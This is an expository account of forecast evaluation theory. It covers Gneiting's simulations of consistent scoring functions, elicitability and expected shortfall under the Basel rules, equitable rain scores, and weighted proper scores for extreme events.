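Gneiting simulated 100,000 daily values of a highly volatile asset. Each value is the square of a draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and a variance σ² that changes from day to day. Today's variance is 0.05, plus 0.75 times yesterday's variance, plus 0.20 times yesterday's asset value, so large values tend to come in clusters. Each day's value has mean σ², which averages 1 over the long run. The distribution is so skewed that about 68% of values fall below that day's mean.

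Three forecasters issue a number each day. The statistician knows σ², the true mean of the outcome, and reports it. The optimist always says 5 and the pessimist always says 0.05. Gneiting scored them with four error measures. Two of these are the absolute percentage error, |x − y|/y, and the relative error, |x − y|/x, where x is the forecast and y is the outcome. Both appear below as fractions, so 1 means 100%.

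| Average score | Squared error | Absolute error | Absolute percentage error | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistician | 5.07 | 0.97 | 258,000 | 0.97 |
| Optimist | 22.73 | 4.35 | 1,396,000 | 0.87 |
| Pessimist | 7.61 | 0.96 | 14,000 | 19.24 |

The statistician is the most skilled of the three forecasters, but she comes first only on squared error. The pessimist beats her narrowly on absolute error and by a wide margin on percentage error, and the optimist beats her on relative error.

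Forecasting the median, which here is only 0.455σ², gives the lowest absolute error. The statistician forecasts the mean, which is well above the median, and by this measure her forecasts are about as bad as the pessimist's, which are usually far too low. The percentage errors are enormous because they are divided by the asset value, which is sometimes almost zero. On those days the percentage error is nearly proportional to the forecast. The optimist's forecast is 100 times the pessimist's, so his average percentage error is also 100 times as large. Relative error divides by the forecast instead, which multiplies each of the pessimist's errors by 20 and reduces the optimist's to a fifth.

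Gneiting then added a fourth forecaster, Mr. Bayes, who has the same information as the statistician but also learns in advance which measure will apply. For each measure he issues the number with the lowest expected penalty, which statisticians call the Bayes rule.

| Measure | Mr. Bayes's forecast | His average score | Best score among the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | σ² | 5.07 | 5.07 (statistician) |
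| Absolute error | 0.455σ² | 0.86 | 0.96 (pessimist) |
| Absolute percentage error | 0.0000000001 | 1.00 | 14,000 (pessimist) |
| Relative error | 2.366σ² | 0.75 | 0.87 (optimist) |

His forecasts range from nearly zero to more than twice the mean, although they all come from the same distribution. The near-zero forecast is useless to an investor, but its percentage error is always almost exactly 100%, and any larger forecast has a higher percentage error on average.

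### Disclosing the score or naming the functional

The simulation is extreme, but the same thing happens with ordinary sales figures. If a shop is equally likely to sell 10, 20 or 40 umbrellas next week, the median is 20 and the mean is 23.3.

| Expected score for a forecast of | 10 | 20 | 23.3 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 333 | 167 | 156 | 433 |
| Absolute error | 13.3 | 10.0 | 11.1 | 16.7 |
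| Absolute percentage error | 42% | 50% | 64% | 133% |
| Relative error | 133% | 50% | 48% | 42% |

Each measure has a different best forecast. If a manager collects forecasts of "next week's sales" and then decides to score them by percentage error, whoever happened to say 10 will win. Another forecaster with the same beliefs, who reasonably took the request to mean the mean, will lose. Gneiting concluded that asking for an unspecified point forecast and then applying some scoring function is "not a meaningful endeavor".

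He proposed two ways to fix this. The manager can announce the scoring function beforehand, so that forecasters can do as Mr. Bayes does. Or she can ask for a particular functional, which is a feature of the predictive distribution such as its mean or its 90% quantile, and use a scoring function that is consistent for it. The meteorologists Allan Murphy and Harald Daan had introduced this use of "consistent" in 1985. If T(F) is the functional of a distribution F, the scoring function S is consistent for T when

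expected S(T(F), Y) ≤ expected S(x, Y)

for every other report x, where the outcome Y follows F. It is strictly consistent if no other report does equally well. Squared error is consistent for the mean and absolute error for the median. The two remedies amount to the same thing, because a scoring function is consistent for a functional exactly when that functional is a best forecast under it.

Gneiting's advice rules out some common practices. The US Census Bureau planned to check its population estimates against the 2010 census with five measures, including root mean squared error and mean absolute percentage error. No estimate can be best on both, since the first requires the mean and the second requires a lower number. Gneiting thought the Bureau's leadership should tell its scientists which functional to aim for. He agreed with the common advice to report several accuracy measures, but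 only if all are consistent for the same functional. He thought forecasting competitions that use measures with different best forecasts should let entrants submit a separate number for each measure.

### Why percentage error favours low forecasts

Percentage error is popular in business, so its bias toward low forecasts has practical consequences. A sales forecast that is too low can be off by at most 100%, but one that is too high can be off by any amount. If the shop forecasts 10 umbrellas and sells 40, the error is 75%, but if it forecasts 40 and sells 10, the error is 300%. A planner whose bonus depends on percentage error therefore has an incentive to forecast low, which makes the shop more likely to run out of umbrellas.

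Gneiting derived the exact size of the bias from a general result about weights. Multiplying a scoring function by a weight w(y) that depends on the outcome changes the best forecast to the same functional of a different distribution, whose density is proportional to w(y) times the original density. Percentage error is the absolute error with weight 1/y. For the umbrellas, the weights 1/10, 1/20 and 1/40 turn the three equal probabilities into 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7, and the median of that distribution is 10. Relative error has a weight of y, which gives probabilities of 1/7, 2/7 and 4/7 and a median of 40. The general result also causes a problem for anyone who tries to give extra weight to extreme events.

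Squaring the percentage error reduces the bias in this example but doesn't remove it, since the best forecast is then 13.3 umbrellas. The weighting result also corrected some figures published by the economist Andrew Patton, who had used simulation to estimate the best forecast of a squared financial return under relative error. For one fat-tailed distribution, he estimated 3.10 times the variance, but the exact answer is 3.40 times.

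### Consistent scores for means and quantiles

Squared error is only one of the scoring functions that are consistent for the mean. Leonard Savage's 1971 result describes them all. Under mild conditions, each one comes from a convex function φ, whose curve bends upward or is straight in places, by the formula

S(x, y) = φ(y) − (φ(x) + φ′(x)(y − x)).

Statisticians call these Bregman functions. The part subtracted from φ(y) is the height at y of the tangent to the curve at x, so the score is the vertical gap at y between the curve and that tangent. With φ(x) = x², the gap is (x − y)².

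To see why they are consistent, write m for the mean of Y. The terms φ(y) have the same average whatever the forecaster reports, and the average of y − x is m − x. Reporting x instead of m therefore raises the expected penalty by

φ(m) − φ(x) − φ′(x)(m − x),

which is the gap at m between the curve and its tangent at x. The gap is never negative, because a convex curve lies above its tangents. Proper scores for a yes/no event have the same structure, with φ equal to −H, because the probability of an event is the mean of a quantity coded 0 or 1.

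Apart from a constant multiplier, squared error is the only Bregman function that depends on nothing but the size and direction of the miss. Others suit particular uses. Taking φ(x) = −ln x for positive quantities gives

S(x, y) = y/x − ln(y/x) − 1,

which econometricians call QLIKE. It depends only on the ratio of outcome to forecast, so a shop can average it over umbrellas and raincoats that sell in very different volumes. It therefore has the main attraction of percentage error, but its best forecast is still the mean, 23.3 umbrellas. Patton and Kevin Sheppard recommended it for forecasts of financial volatility because it makes real differences between forecasters easier to detect.

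For a quantile at level α, the consistent functions are

S(x, y) = (1{x ≥ y} − α)(g(x) − g(y)),

where g is any function that never decreases. Gneiting calls them generalised piecewise linear. With g(x) = x this is the quantile score. Other choices of g transform both numbers first, for example by taking logarithms. This does no harm, because the 90% quantile of the logarithm of rainfall is the logarithm of its 90% quantile. The mean has no such property, since the logarithm of the mean is generally not the mean of the logarithm.

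Knowing the functional therefore narrows the choice of score but doesn't settle it, and two forecasters can still change places when the analyst switches between consistent functions. (Later work breaks all of these functions down into elementary scores, which makes it possible to check every one at once.)

Any scoring function S that is consistent for a functional T also yields a proper scoring rule for whole distributions. The scorer calculates T(F) from the issued distribution F and applies S to that number. The same construction turns a decision problem into a proper score, with T(F) as the user's best action. Like most scores built this way, the result is rarely strictly proper.

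### Functionals that no score can elicit

Following work by Nicolas Lambert, David Pennock and Yoav Shoham in 2008, statisticians call a functional elicitable if it has a strictly consistent scoring function. Means and quantiles are elicitable, but the variance is not.

Kent Osband's 1985 doctoral thesis described a simple test that identifies many functionals with no strictly consistent score. Suppose a functional has the same value t for two distributions, and a coin toss decides which of them the outcome will come from. If a strictly consistent score existed, t would be the best report under each distribution. The expected score under the resulting mixture is the average of the two expected scores, so t would be the best report there too. An elicitable functional must therefore also equal t for the mixture. This property is called having convex level sets.

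The variance fails this test. A quantity certain to be 0 and a quantity certain to be 10 both have zero variance, but a quantity equally likely to be 0 or 10 has a variance of 25.

Gneiting's most controversial example was expected shortfall, a measure of financial risk that he called conditional value-at-risk. Banks had mostly used value at risk, which is a quantile of the loss distribution. A value at risk of 5 million euros at the 99% level means the bank expects to lose more than 5 million on only one day in a hundred. Expected shortfall is the average loss on the worst days, for example the worst 10%.

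Many risk specialists prefer expected shortfall because value at risk doesn't measure how large the losses beyond the quantile are. Value at risk can also rise when a bank spreads its risks. Suppose each of two independent loans has a 4% chance of losing 100 euros. At the 95% level, each has a value at risk of zero, but together they have a 7.8% chance of at least one loss, so their joint value at risk is 100 euros. Expected shortfall at that level is 80 euros for each loan and 103 for the pair, which is less than the sum of 160 and so reflects the benefit of holding both. *What is the best risk measure in practice?* (2013) also notes these advantages of expected shortfall, but describes its lack of elicitability as a potential deficiency for judging forecasts.

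Here is Gneiting's counterexample with small numbers. Two portfolios have the following losses, in millions of euros, and we want the average of the worst 10%.

| Loss | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 10 | Expected shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portfolio A | 90% | 5% | – | – | 5% | 6 |
| Portfolio B | – | – | 90% | 10% | – | 6 |
| Coin toss between A and B | 45% | 2.5% | 45% | 5% | 2.5% | 6.5 |

Half of portfolio A's worst 10% are losses of 2 and half are losses of 10, so they average 6. Portfolio B's worst 10% are all losses of 6. If a coin toss decides which portfolio the bank holds, the worst 10% consists of all the losses of 10 and 6, plus enough losses of 4 to make up the last 2.5%, and the average rises to 6.5. This is because portfolio B's losses of 4 replace portfolio A's losses of 2 among the worst. Expected shortfall therefore fails Osband's test, and no scoring function can be strictly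 consistent for it. Stefan Weber had reached an equivalent result in 2006.

Gneiting thought this might partly explain why so few researchers had evaluated forecasts of expected shortfall. In a 2012 talk at a Bundesbank workshop, he suggested that expected shortfall might not be the ideal measure for the international banking rules then being revised.

### Scoring expected shortfall together with a quantile

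The variance is not elicitable alone, but one can score it together with the mean. The variance equals the mean of Y² minus the square of the mean of Y, so a forecaster who reports the mean and the variance has in effect reported the means of Y and Y². Both of those means are elicitable, and *Constructing elicitable risk measures* (2025) gives the pair as a simple case in which one can add a separate score for each part.

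Rafael Frongillo and Ian Kash conjectured that such conversions were generally the only way to score a functional that is not elicitable. Fissler and Ziegel (2015) refuted it in *Higher order elicitability and Osband's principle*. They proved that expected shortfall and value at risk at the same level are jointly elicitable under mild conditions, even though no such conversion is available.

One of their scores is fairly easy to follow. Let q be the reported quantile at level α, let e be the reported expected shortfall, and let y be the loss. First calculate

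M = q + (excess of y over q) / (1 − α),

where the excess is zero if y is below q. Raising q by a small amount raises the first term by that amount, and lowers the second on average by the same amount times the chance of a loss above q, divided by 1 − α. The two changes balance when that chance is 1 − α, so the average of M is lowest when q is the true quantile. Its lowest value is the expected shortfall. For positive e, the penalty is then

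S(q, e, y) = ln e + M/e − 1.

If M averages m, the expected penalty is lowest at e = m, where it equals ln m. The forecaster can lower that minimum only by reducing m, which is smallest when she reports the true quantile, so she does best by reporting both numbers honestly. In the coin-toss example, the 90% quantile is 4. Reporting 4 and 6.5 gives an expected penalty of 1.872, compared with 1.875 for 4 and 6.

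The counterexample no longer applies because the portfolios have the same expected shortfall but different 90% quantiles. Any number from 0 to 2 is a 90% quantile for portfolio A, and any number from 4 to 6 is one for portfolio B, so the correct pair of reports differs between the two.

*Elicitability and its Application in Risk Management* (2017) points out that joint scoring can compare only joint estimates. If one bank has the better estimate of expected shortfall and another the better estimate of the quantile, the score ranks the pairs but can't show which shortfall estimate is better. *What is the best risk measure in practice?* suggests two steps instead. An analyst first estimates the quantile, then treats it as fixed and estimates expected shortfall as the mean of the losses beyond it. This is simple, but an error in the quantile carries over into the second step.

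### Backtesting and the Basel rules

Banks and regulators backtest risk forecasts by comparing them with the losses that followed. Gneiting's result led to a dispute about whether anyone could backtest expected shortfall. According to *Multinomial VaR Backtests* (2016), Carlo Acerbi and Balázs Székely replied that elicitability is irrelevant to checking whether a model is correct, and later proposed a separate notion of "backtestability" that expected shortfall satisfies.

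Fissler, Ziegel and Gneiting (2015), in *Expected Shortfall is jointly elicitable with Value at Risk*, agreed with them about checking a single model. If a bank's quantiles and expected shortfalls are right, for example, M − e should average zero, and one can test this without a scoring function. But they argued that regulators also need to compare models. A bank whose own model fails a backtest must switch to the regulator's standard method, which might fail the same test or be worse than the model it replaces.

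Fissler and colleagues' comparative backtest takes the difference between the average scores of the bank's model and the standard method, and divides it by an estimate of its standard deviation. The bank is in the green zone if its model is significantly better, in the red zone if it is significantly worse, and in the yellow zone if the difference is not significant. A bank in the yellow zone passes if the regulator must show that the bank's model is worse, but fails if the bank must show that its model is better. They compared the second, stricter rule to drug regulation, where a manufacturer has to demonstrate that a medicine works.

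They tested the idea on the simulation that Gneiting and colleagues had used in 2007 to compare forecasters with flat histograms. Each run had 250 days, about a year of trading, and they repeated it 10,000 times. When the bank used the ideal forecaster's distributions and the standard method used the climatological ones, all the tests worked about equally well. The traditional test of expected shortfall put the bank in the green zone 94% of the time, and the joint comparative test did so 87% of the time. When they swapped the two methods, the comparative tests exposed the bank's crude model, but the traditional tests accepted it although a much better one was available. A traditional test can't detect this problem because it evaluates forecasts only against the information used to make them.

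Nolde and Ziegel (2016), in *Elicitability and backtesting*, recommended adding comparative backtests to the traditional ones instead of replacing them. They also showed by simulation that a bank may rank methods unreasonably if it chooses its model to do well on a traditional test statistic. As an alternative to expected shortfall, they considered expectiles, which generalise the mean as quantiles generalise the median. Certain expectiles are the only risk measures that are elicitable and also properly reflect the benefit of spreading risks. But they are harder to explain to a bank's board than expected shortfall, which is an average of the worst losses.

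Regulators chose expected shortfall anyway. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Internal models approach* requires banks that use their own models for market risk to calculate expected shortfall daily at the 97.5% level. Nolde and Ziegel explain that, for a normal distribution, this level gives about the same figure as the 99% value at risk that the Committee used before. Both are about 2.3 standard deviations above the mean.

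To use its own models, a bank must also pass bank-wide backtests under a companion chapter from the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision. The rules published by the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) extend this requirement to each trading desk. A desk must also pass a test of whether its risk model accounts for its profits and losses, and the bank must update both sets of results every quarter. The backtests count the days on which losses exceed value at risk. The rules therefore set capital by expected shortfall but check the models through quantiles, which avoids the dispute but gives little information about the size of the largest losses. As a partial remedy, *Multinomial VaR Backtests* proposes testing several tail quantiles at once as an indirect check on expected shortfall.

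### Objections to asking for one functional

Gneiting's approach requires whoever requests a forecast to know which functional they need, but different users may need different ones. A town's treasurer needs the mean cost of gritting the roads, while the depot manager needs a high quantile of demand for salt. One can ask for both numbers, and scoring them is straightforward. Fissler and Ziegel proved that, under certain conditions, every strictly consistent score for a set of quantiles is a sum of separate scores, one for each quantile. But an agency that publishes one number per town can't satisfy both users. As the list of functionals grows, it becomes simpler to ask for the whole distribution, which Gneiting originally preferred.

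The economist Gianni Amisano (2012) questioned that preference in *Discussion of the paper*, a response at the Bundesbank workshop. Amisano summed up Gneiting's advice on making point forecasts as "Better not do it", and asked whether they might still have a positive role. A forecaster who issues only a mean commits to fewer assumptions, and her forecast may hold up better if the rest of her model is wrong. Amisano also asked what to do when some models in a pool produce distributions and others only point forecasts.

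His first point is a good one, and consistent scores support it. A forecaster can fit a model for the mean by minimising squared error, or one for the 90% quantile by minimising the quantile score, without specifying the rest of the distribution. She still needs to know which functional she is estimating. The theory is less useful for mixed pools. An analyst can compare all the models on the mean, for example, but doing so discards everything else in the distributions.

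Economists had also found that conventional error measures were a poor guide to trading profits, as Gordon Leitch and Ernest Tanner reported for interest-rate forecasts in 1991. Gneiting argued in his 2012 talk that this puzzle would disappear if forecasters derived point forecasts from distributions and analysts scored them consistently. He presented his student Sam Dörken's attempt to repeat the study this way, with data for 1982 to 1996. The correlation between squared error and the profits from four trading rules ranged from 0.45 to 0.65 in size, and for absolute error from 0.37 to 0.59. These correlations are substantial, but weaker than those among the profits from the four rules, which ranged from 0.80 to 0.94. Consistent scoring seems to have reduced the puzzle without removing it.

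### What forecasters do under equitable scores

Meteorologists have often scored single-valued rain forecasts without naming a functional. Many of them looked for equitability, a property that Lev Gandin and Allan Murphy named in 1992. A score is equitable if every constant forecast has the same expected score in the local climate. Someone who says "dry" every day in a desert then does no better than someone who says "heavy rain" every day. One such score, SEEPS (Stable Equitable Error in Probability Space), is now widely used for rain forecasts from both physics-based and machine-learning models.

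Taggart and Loveday (2026), in *On equitable scoring functions and optimal forecasting behaviour*, worked out how a forecaster can get the best expected result under these scores. For a single threshold, such as 10 mm of rain, an equitable score must penalise a missed event more heavily where the event is rarer. The forecaster then does best to predict more than 10 mm whenever its probability is higher than usual for that place, even if that probability is small. Under most equitable scores, including SEEPS, the best forecast is therefore a crossing point, where the chance of exceeding an amount goes from higher than usual to lower than usual as the amount increases.

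Taggart and Loveday illustrated the consequences with a band of showers crossing nine places with different climates. The predictive distribution is the same everywhere, with a 65% chance of rain, a median of 2.5 mm, a mean of 2.9 mm and a 2.5% chance of more than 10 mm. In the driest place, where it rains on 10% of days, the best forecast under one equitable score is 11.6 mm. The 2.5% chance of more than 10 mm is small, but it is higher than the usual chance there of about 1.4%. In the wettest place, where it rains on 90% of days, a 65% chance of rain is lower than usual, and the best forecast is 0 mm.

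SEEPS, which sorts rainfall amounts into dry, light and heavy, has the same effect. With this predictive distribution, a forecaster should predict heavy rain wherever it normally rains on at most 40% of days, and dry weather wherever it rains on at least 70%. A map of such forecasts would be hard to read without knowing the climate at every point. Calling a weather model better because it scores well on SEEPS would also be misleading if it scores well by producing too much rain in dry regions and too little in wet ones.

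Supporters have argued that equitable scores encourage forecasts that vary as much as the weather does. The mean of a predictive distribution varies less than the weather, because it leaves out the part that nobody can foresee. Taggart and Loveday tested this argument with perfectly calibrated normal forecasts of a quantity with a standard deviation of 3.

| Standard deviation of | Hard to predict | Easier to predict |
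|---|---|---|
| Outcomes | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Mean forecasts | 1.3 | 2.7 |
| Crossing-point forecasts | 12.7 | 4.9 |

The crossing points vary too much, and in both cases the mean forecasts match the spread of the outcomes more closely. Results for forecasts in categories were more mixed.

Equitable scores can be proper when applied to whole distributions, but they are then insensitive to large errors. Suppose the local climate has a mean of 20 °C and a standard deviation of 10 °C. A forecaster believes tomorrow's maximum will be normal with a mean of 28 °C and a standard deviation of 4 °C. Under one such score, she would expect the same result if she reported a standard deviation of 1 °C or 9 °C instead, because the score depends only on whether each of her quantiles is above or below the matching climate quantile.

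Taggart and Loveday recommend deciding first what kind of forecast users need. For rain they make a case for forecasting the mean, partly because mean amounts for separate hours or places add up to the mean for a whole day or river catchment. A weather service worried that a few downpours will dominate the squared error can choose a Bregman function that grows more slowly. If it wants to keep categories like those of SEEPS, it can use scores under which the best category is the one that contains the mean or the median. SEEPS remains suitable for users who want to know where rain is more likely than usual, provided they understand the forecast that way.

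## Judging forecasts of extreme events, 2011 to 2017

People often judge forecasters only after a disaster. An earthquake killed 309 people in L'Aquila, Italy, in 2009, and in 2012 a court convicted six scientists and a government official of manslaughter after a trial over their failure to warn the public. The scientists' acquittal became final in 2015. By contrast, economists who had predicted the financial crisis of 2007–08 gained a reputation for superior foresight.

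Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2017) explain in *Forecaster's Dilemma* why it is a bad idea to judge forecasters only when a catastrophe has happened. The best strategy is then to predict catastrophe every time, so honest forecasters have to choose between accuracy and reputation.

### The extremist forecaster

Lerch and colleagues demonstrated the problem with a simulation like the four-forecaster one from 2007. The predictable part of the outcome, μ, has a variance of 1/3, and chance adds a variance of 2/3. The perfect forecaster knows μ, like the ideal forecaster in 2007, and the unconditional forecaster ignores it, like the climatological one. The extremist knows μ but always adds 2.5 to it.

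| Average score | Perfect | Unconditional | Extremist |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRPS, all outcomes | 0.46 | 0.57 | 2.05 |
| CRPS, largest 5% of outcomes | 0.96 | 1.48 | 0.79 |
| Logarithmic score, all outcomes | 1.22 | 1.42 | 5.90 |
| Logarithmic score, largest 5% of outcomes | 2.30 | 3.03 | 1.88 |

The extremist is by far the worst forecaster over all outcomes, but the best on the largest 5%. Those outcomes average about 2.1, and on average only a third of that comes from μ, while the rest is unpredictable. The perfect forecaster's distributions on these occasions are therefore centred on about 0.7, 1.4 too low, while the extremist's are centred on about 3.2, only 1.1 too high.

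Selecting cases by the forecast instead of the outcome avoids this problem. The outcomes average 1 when the perfect forecaster's distribution is centred on 1, but they average 0.5 when the extremist's is centred on 3, which makes his bias obvious.

The dilemma is worst when outcomes are hard to predict. If μ accounted for nearly all the variation, the perfect forecaster would predict most extremes and score best even on the largest 5% of outcomes. Earthquakes are much harder to predict, and even the best methods give low probabilities before a large one. Economic forecasting has similar difficulties. Lerch and colleagues cite Jerker Denrell and Christina Fang's study of the *Wall Street Journal*'s survey of economists, which found that forecasters who did well on extreme outcomes tended to do worse overall.

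### Why weighting the outcome fails

The crudest way to emphasise extremes is to discard ordinary outcomes. A gentler way is to keep every case but multiply its score by a weight w(y) that is larger for extreme outcomes. Gneiting and Roopesh Ranjan showed in 2011 that this also encourages dishonest forecasts.

Suppose S₀ is a proper score and the forecaster believes the outcome has density g. If she reports F, her expected weighted penalty is

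∫ w(y) S₀(F, y) g(y) dy = c × ∫ S₀(F, y) f*(y) dy,

where f*(y) = w(y)g(y)/c, and c is the number that makes f* a probability density. The integral on the right is the ordinary expected penalty of someone who believes f*. Because S₀ is proper, it is lowest when the report is f*. The forecaster therefore does best to multiply her true density by the weight and rescale it. Gneiting's result about percentage errors, which favour low sales forecasts, has the same form.

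If a town scores its frost forecaster only on frosty nights, the weight is 1 below 0 °C and 0 above it. Her best report is tonight's forecast with everything above 0 °C removed and the rest scaled up to 100%, so she does best to say every night that frost is certain. A milder weight has a smaller effect. If the weight grows by about 10% for each degree colder, her best report is a normal distribution with a mean of 1.1 °C instead of 2 °C, which raises the stated chance of frost from 25% to 36%.

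The same thing happens when a computer fits a forecasting model to a weighted score. In *Improving probabilistic forecasts of extreme wind speeds by training statistical post-processing models*, Wessel, Ferro and colleagues (2024) fitted a model to wind speeds at 124 British weather stations, using the CRPS multiplied by a weight that grew with the observed wind. On test cases with winds above each station's 90th percentile, the model had a 26% better CRPS than a model fitted with the ordinary CRPS. But over all test cases, its Brier score for winds that strong was 18% worse, because it predicted them much too often.

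### Proper scores for a region of interest

Gneiting and Ranjan's solution was to put the weight on the thresholds of the CRPS instead of on the outcome:

twCRPS(F, y) = ∫ w(x) (F(x) − 1{y ≤ x})² dx.

This is the threshold-weighted CRPS. It is a weighted sum of Brier scores whose weights don't depend on the outcome, so it is proper for any nonnegative weights. For frost, one can set w(x) to 1 for thresholds up to 0 °C and to 0 for higher ones.

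If tonight's minimum is −1 °C, the forecast with a standard deviation of 3 °C then scores 0.66 °C, compared with 1.81 °C under the full CRPS. The narrow forecast, with a standard deviation of 0.5 °C, scores 1.00 °C. If there is no frost, the wider forecast scores 0.06 °C however mild the night is, because it gave some probability to frost, and the narrow forecast scores almost zero.

The next table compares the expected penalties for these forecasts with those for reporting that frost is certain, over many nights for which tonight's forecast is correct.

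| Expected penalty, in °C | Tonight's forecast | Narrow forecast | Frost certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRPS, all nights | 1.69 | 2.14 | 3.40 |
| CRPS, frosty nights only | 2.50 | 3.51 | 0.79 |
| Threshold-weighted CRPS, all nights | 0.39 | 0.45 | 0.95 |

The threshold-weighted score does not depend on how a forecaster spreads her probability above 0 °C, but it still penalises false alarms. Wessel and colleagues give a simple way to compute it, which is to move all the forecast probability outside the region of interest to the region's edge, do the same with any outcome outside the region, and calculate the ordinary CRPS. With simulated temperatures, this means replacing every value above 0 °C with 0 °C.

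Cees Diks, Valentyn Panchenko and Dick van Dijk adapted the logarithmic score, also in 2011. Holzmann and Klar (2016), in *Weighted scoring rules and hypothesis testing*, recount that Gianni Amisano and Raffaella Giacomini had proposed multiplying that score by a weight on the outcome in 2007, which made it improper. Diks and his co-authors offered two proper replacements. Let f be the forecast density, let w lie between 0 and 1, and let W = ∫ w(x) f(x) dx. When w is 1 inside a region and 0 outside, W is the forecast probability of that region. The conditional likelihood score is

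CL(F, y) = −w(y) ln(f(y)/W),

and the censored likelihood score is

CSL(F, y) = −w(y) ln f(y) − (1 − w(y)) ln(1 − W).

The conditional score evaluates only the shape of the forecast inside the region. Tonight's forecast scores 1.14 if the minimum is −1 °C and zero if there is no frost. The report that frost is certain gets the same scores because it has the same shape below 0 °C. The censored score also evaluates the probability of frost. Under it, tonight's forecast scores 2.52 if the minimum is −1 °C, the same as under the ordinary logarithmic score, and −ln 0.75, or about 0.29, if there is no frost. The report that frost is certain gets an infinite penalty if there is none. The censored score is the better choice for a user who needs to know whether an extreme event will happen.

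In the simulation by Lerch and colleagues, all three proper scores ranked the perfect forecaster first and the extremist last. With all the weight on thresholds above 1.64, where the top 5% of outcomes begin, the threshold-weighted CRPS was 0.018 for the perfect forecaster, 0.019 for the unconditional one and 0.575 for the extremist. The censored score separated the perfect and unconditional forecasters more clearly, at 0.164 and 0.204.

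Lerch and colleagues saw no obvious way to do the same for point forecasts. *Evaluation of point forecasts for extreme events using consistent scoring functions* (2021) supplied one, which is to split a consistent score into parts that are each consistent but emphasise different ranges. For the mean, one can use a Bregman function φ that is flat up to a threshold. If φ(x) is zero up to 10 mm of rain and (x − 10)² above that, the penalty is zero when forecast and outcome are both below 10 mm. It is 25 for forecasting 5 mm when 15 mm falls, and 75 for forecasting 15 mm when 5 mm falls. Both misses have a squared error of 100, and the rest of that error is counted in the part of the score that emphasises light rain.

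### US growth and inflation

Lerch and colleagues also compared four models of quarterly US economic growth and inflation for 1985 to mid-2011. Two used only past values of the series they were forecasting. The other two modelled growth, inflation, unemployment and a short-term interest rate together. In each pair, one model had fixed parameters and the other had parameters and volatility that could change over time.

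The restricted scores below use only the extreme quarters, those with growth below 0.1% or inflation above 0.98%. These make up about a tenth of the total. The threshold-weighted scores put all their weight on the same ranges but use every quarter.

| CRPS, one quarter ahead | One series, fixed | One series, changing | Four series, fixed | Four series, changing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth, all quarters | 0.330 | 0.292 | 0.385 | 0.359 |
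| Growth, restricted | 0.654 | 0.659 | 0.827 | 0.798 |
| Growth, threshold-weighted | 0.062 | 0.052 | 0.062 | 0.059 |
| Inflation, all quarters | 0.167 | 0.143 | 0.170 | 0.162 |
| Inflation, restricted | 0.214 | 0.236 | 0.203 | 0.302 |
| Inflation, threshold-weighted | 0.026 | 0.018 | 0.026 | 0.022 |

The one-series model with changing parameters had the best ordinary and threshold-weighted scores for both growth and inflation. It lost its lead under the restricted scores, falling to third for inflation. The restricted scores also implied that all four models predicted high inflation better four quarters ahead than one quarter ahead, which is hard to believe.

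The threshold-weighted CRPS corrected the mistake, but it mostly agreed with the ordinary CRPS and generally gave weaker evidence of differences between models. This raises the question of whether a weighted score is worth using.

### The case against weighting

Analysts often compare two forecasters with a test that Francis Diebold and Roberto Mariano published in 1995. The comparative backtest for banks is a test of this type. A good score for this purpose gives the test high power, making it likely to detect a real difference between the forecasters.

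Lerch and colleagues argued that focusing a score on the tail does not necessarily make it better at detecting errors there. They used a theorem that Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved in 1933. Suppose the data come from one of two fully specified distributions, f₀ or f₁. Among all tests with the same rate of false alarms, the most powerful one uses the ratio of the probability densities that f₁ and f₀ gave to the data. The logarithm of this ratio is the difference between the two forecasts' total logarithmic scores, so if one of the forecasts is right, no weighted score can give a more powerful test. The Diebold–Mariano test only approximates this most powerful test, because it has to estimate how much the score differences vary.

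Simulations by Lerch and colleagues supported the argument. They compared a normal distribution with a fatter-tailed one, in a setting that Diks and his co-authors had used to show the benefits of weighting. When the weighted scores concentrated on the far tail, the test based on the ordinary logarithmic score had much higher power than the tests based on weighted scores. The two distributions also differ near the centre, where there are many more observations, and the weighted scores left out that evidence.

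Lerch and colleagues then designed an experiment to favour weighting. They compared two incorrect forecasts that differed only above zero. One was an equal mixture of the true distribution and the other forecast, so it was better under every proper score. When the true distribution had a light tail, tests based on the threshold-weighted CRPS and the censored score identified the better forecast more often as the threshold rose. When the tail was heavy, the power of these tests fell towards zero, and they increasingly favoured the worse forecast.

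In the frost example, tonight's forecast has a threshold-weighted score of 0.06 °C on every night without frost, and the narrow one scores almost zero. In a month with no frosts, the narrow forecast would score better every night, although it is badly overconfident. If no outcome reaches the region of interest, the forecaster who gave that region the least probability gets the best score. The weighted score is still proper, but its average is informative only if there are enough extreme events.

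### When a weighted score is the right choice

Holzmann and Klar replied that power to detect any difference is the wrong criterion for someone who cares only about one region. Suppose a forecast is correct above zero but has too much probability far below it. A user concerned only with high values has no reason to reject it, but a test on an unweighted score may reject it. Errors outside the region can also hide a difference within it. In one of their simulations, one forecast's left tail was too heavy, and the other's right tail was too heavy by the same amount. Tests on unweighted scores favoured neither because the two were equally wrong overall, but weighted scores could show which one had the correct right tail.

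They also proved that, if observations are independent, the censored likelihood score gives the most powerful one-sided test among weighted scores that depend on the forecast only within the region. The proof applies the Neyman–Pearson argument to the case where the user doesn't care how either forecast distributes probability outside the region.

In a study of Deutsche Bank's share price, they made about 1,500 one-day-ahead forecasts with each of two models of daily returns. Both models had fat tails, but one was symmetric and the other allowed for skewness. Test statistics above about 2 or below about −2 are significant at the 5% level, and positive values favour the skewed model.

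| Score | Test statistic |
|---|---|
| Ordinary logarithmic score | −0.39 |
| Censored score, losses of 1% or more | 2.38 |
| Censored score, gains only | −1.93 |

The skewed and symmetric models appear equally good under the ordinary score, but the skewed model was better for large losses and the symmetric one seemed better for gains. A risk manager should therefore prefer the skewed model, although a statistic of 2.38 is only moderate evidence given that several scores and regions were tested.

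Both arguments are sound because they concern different questions. The ordinary logarithmic score, applied to all the data, is the one to use for finding out whether a forecast is wrong anywhere. A weighted score is better for choosing between imperfect forecasts when errors outside a known region don't affect the user. The user should choose the region before seeing the results, and the record must include enough outcomes in that region.

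### What no score can detect

Brehmer and Strokorb (2019), in *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties*, proved that a forecast with a completely wrong tail can have an expected score arbitrarily close to the best possible one. This holds for every proper score with finite expected values, including the weighted ones, and the problem would remain even with an unlimited number of observations.

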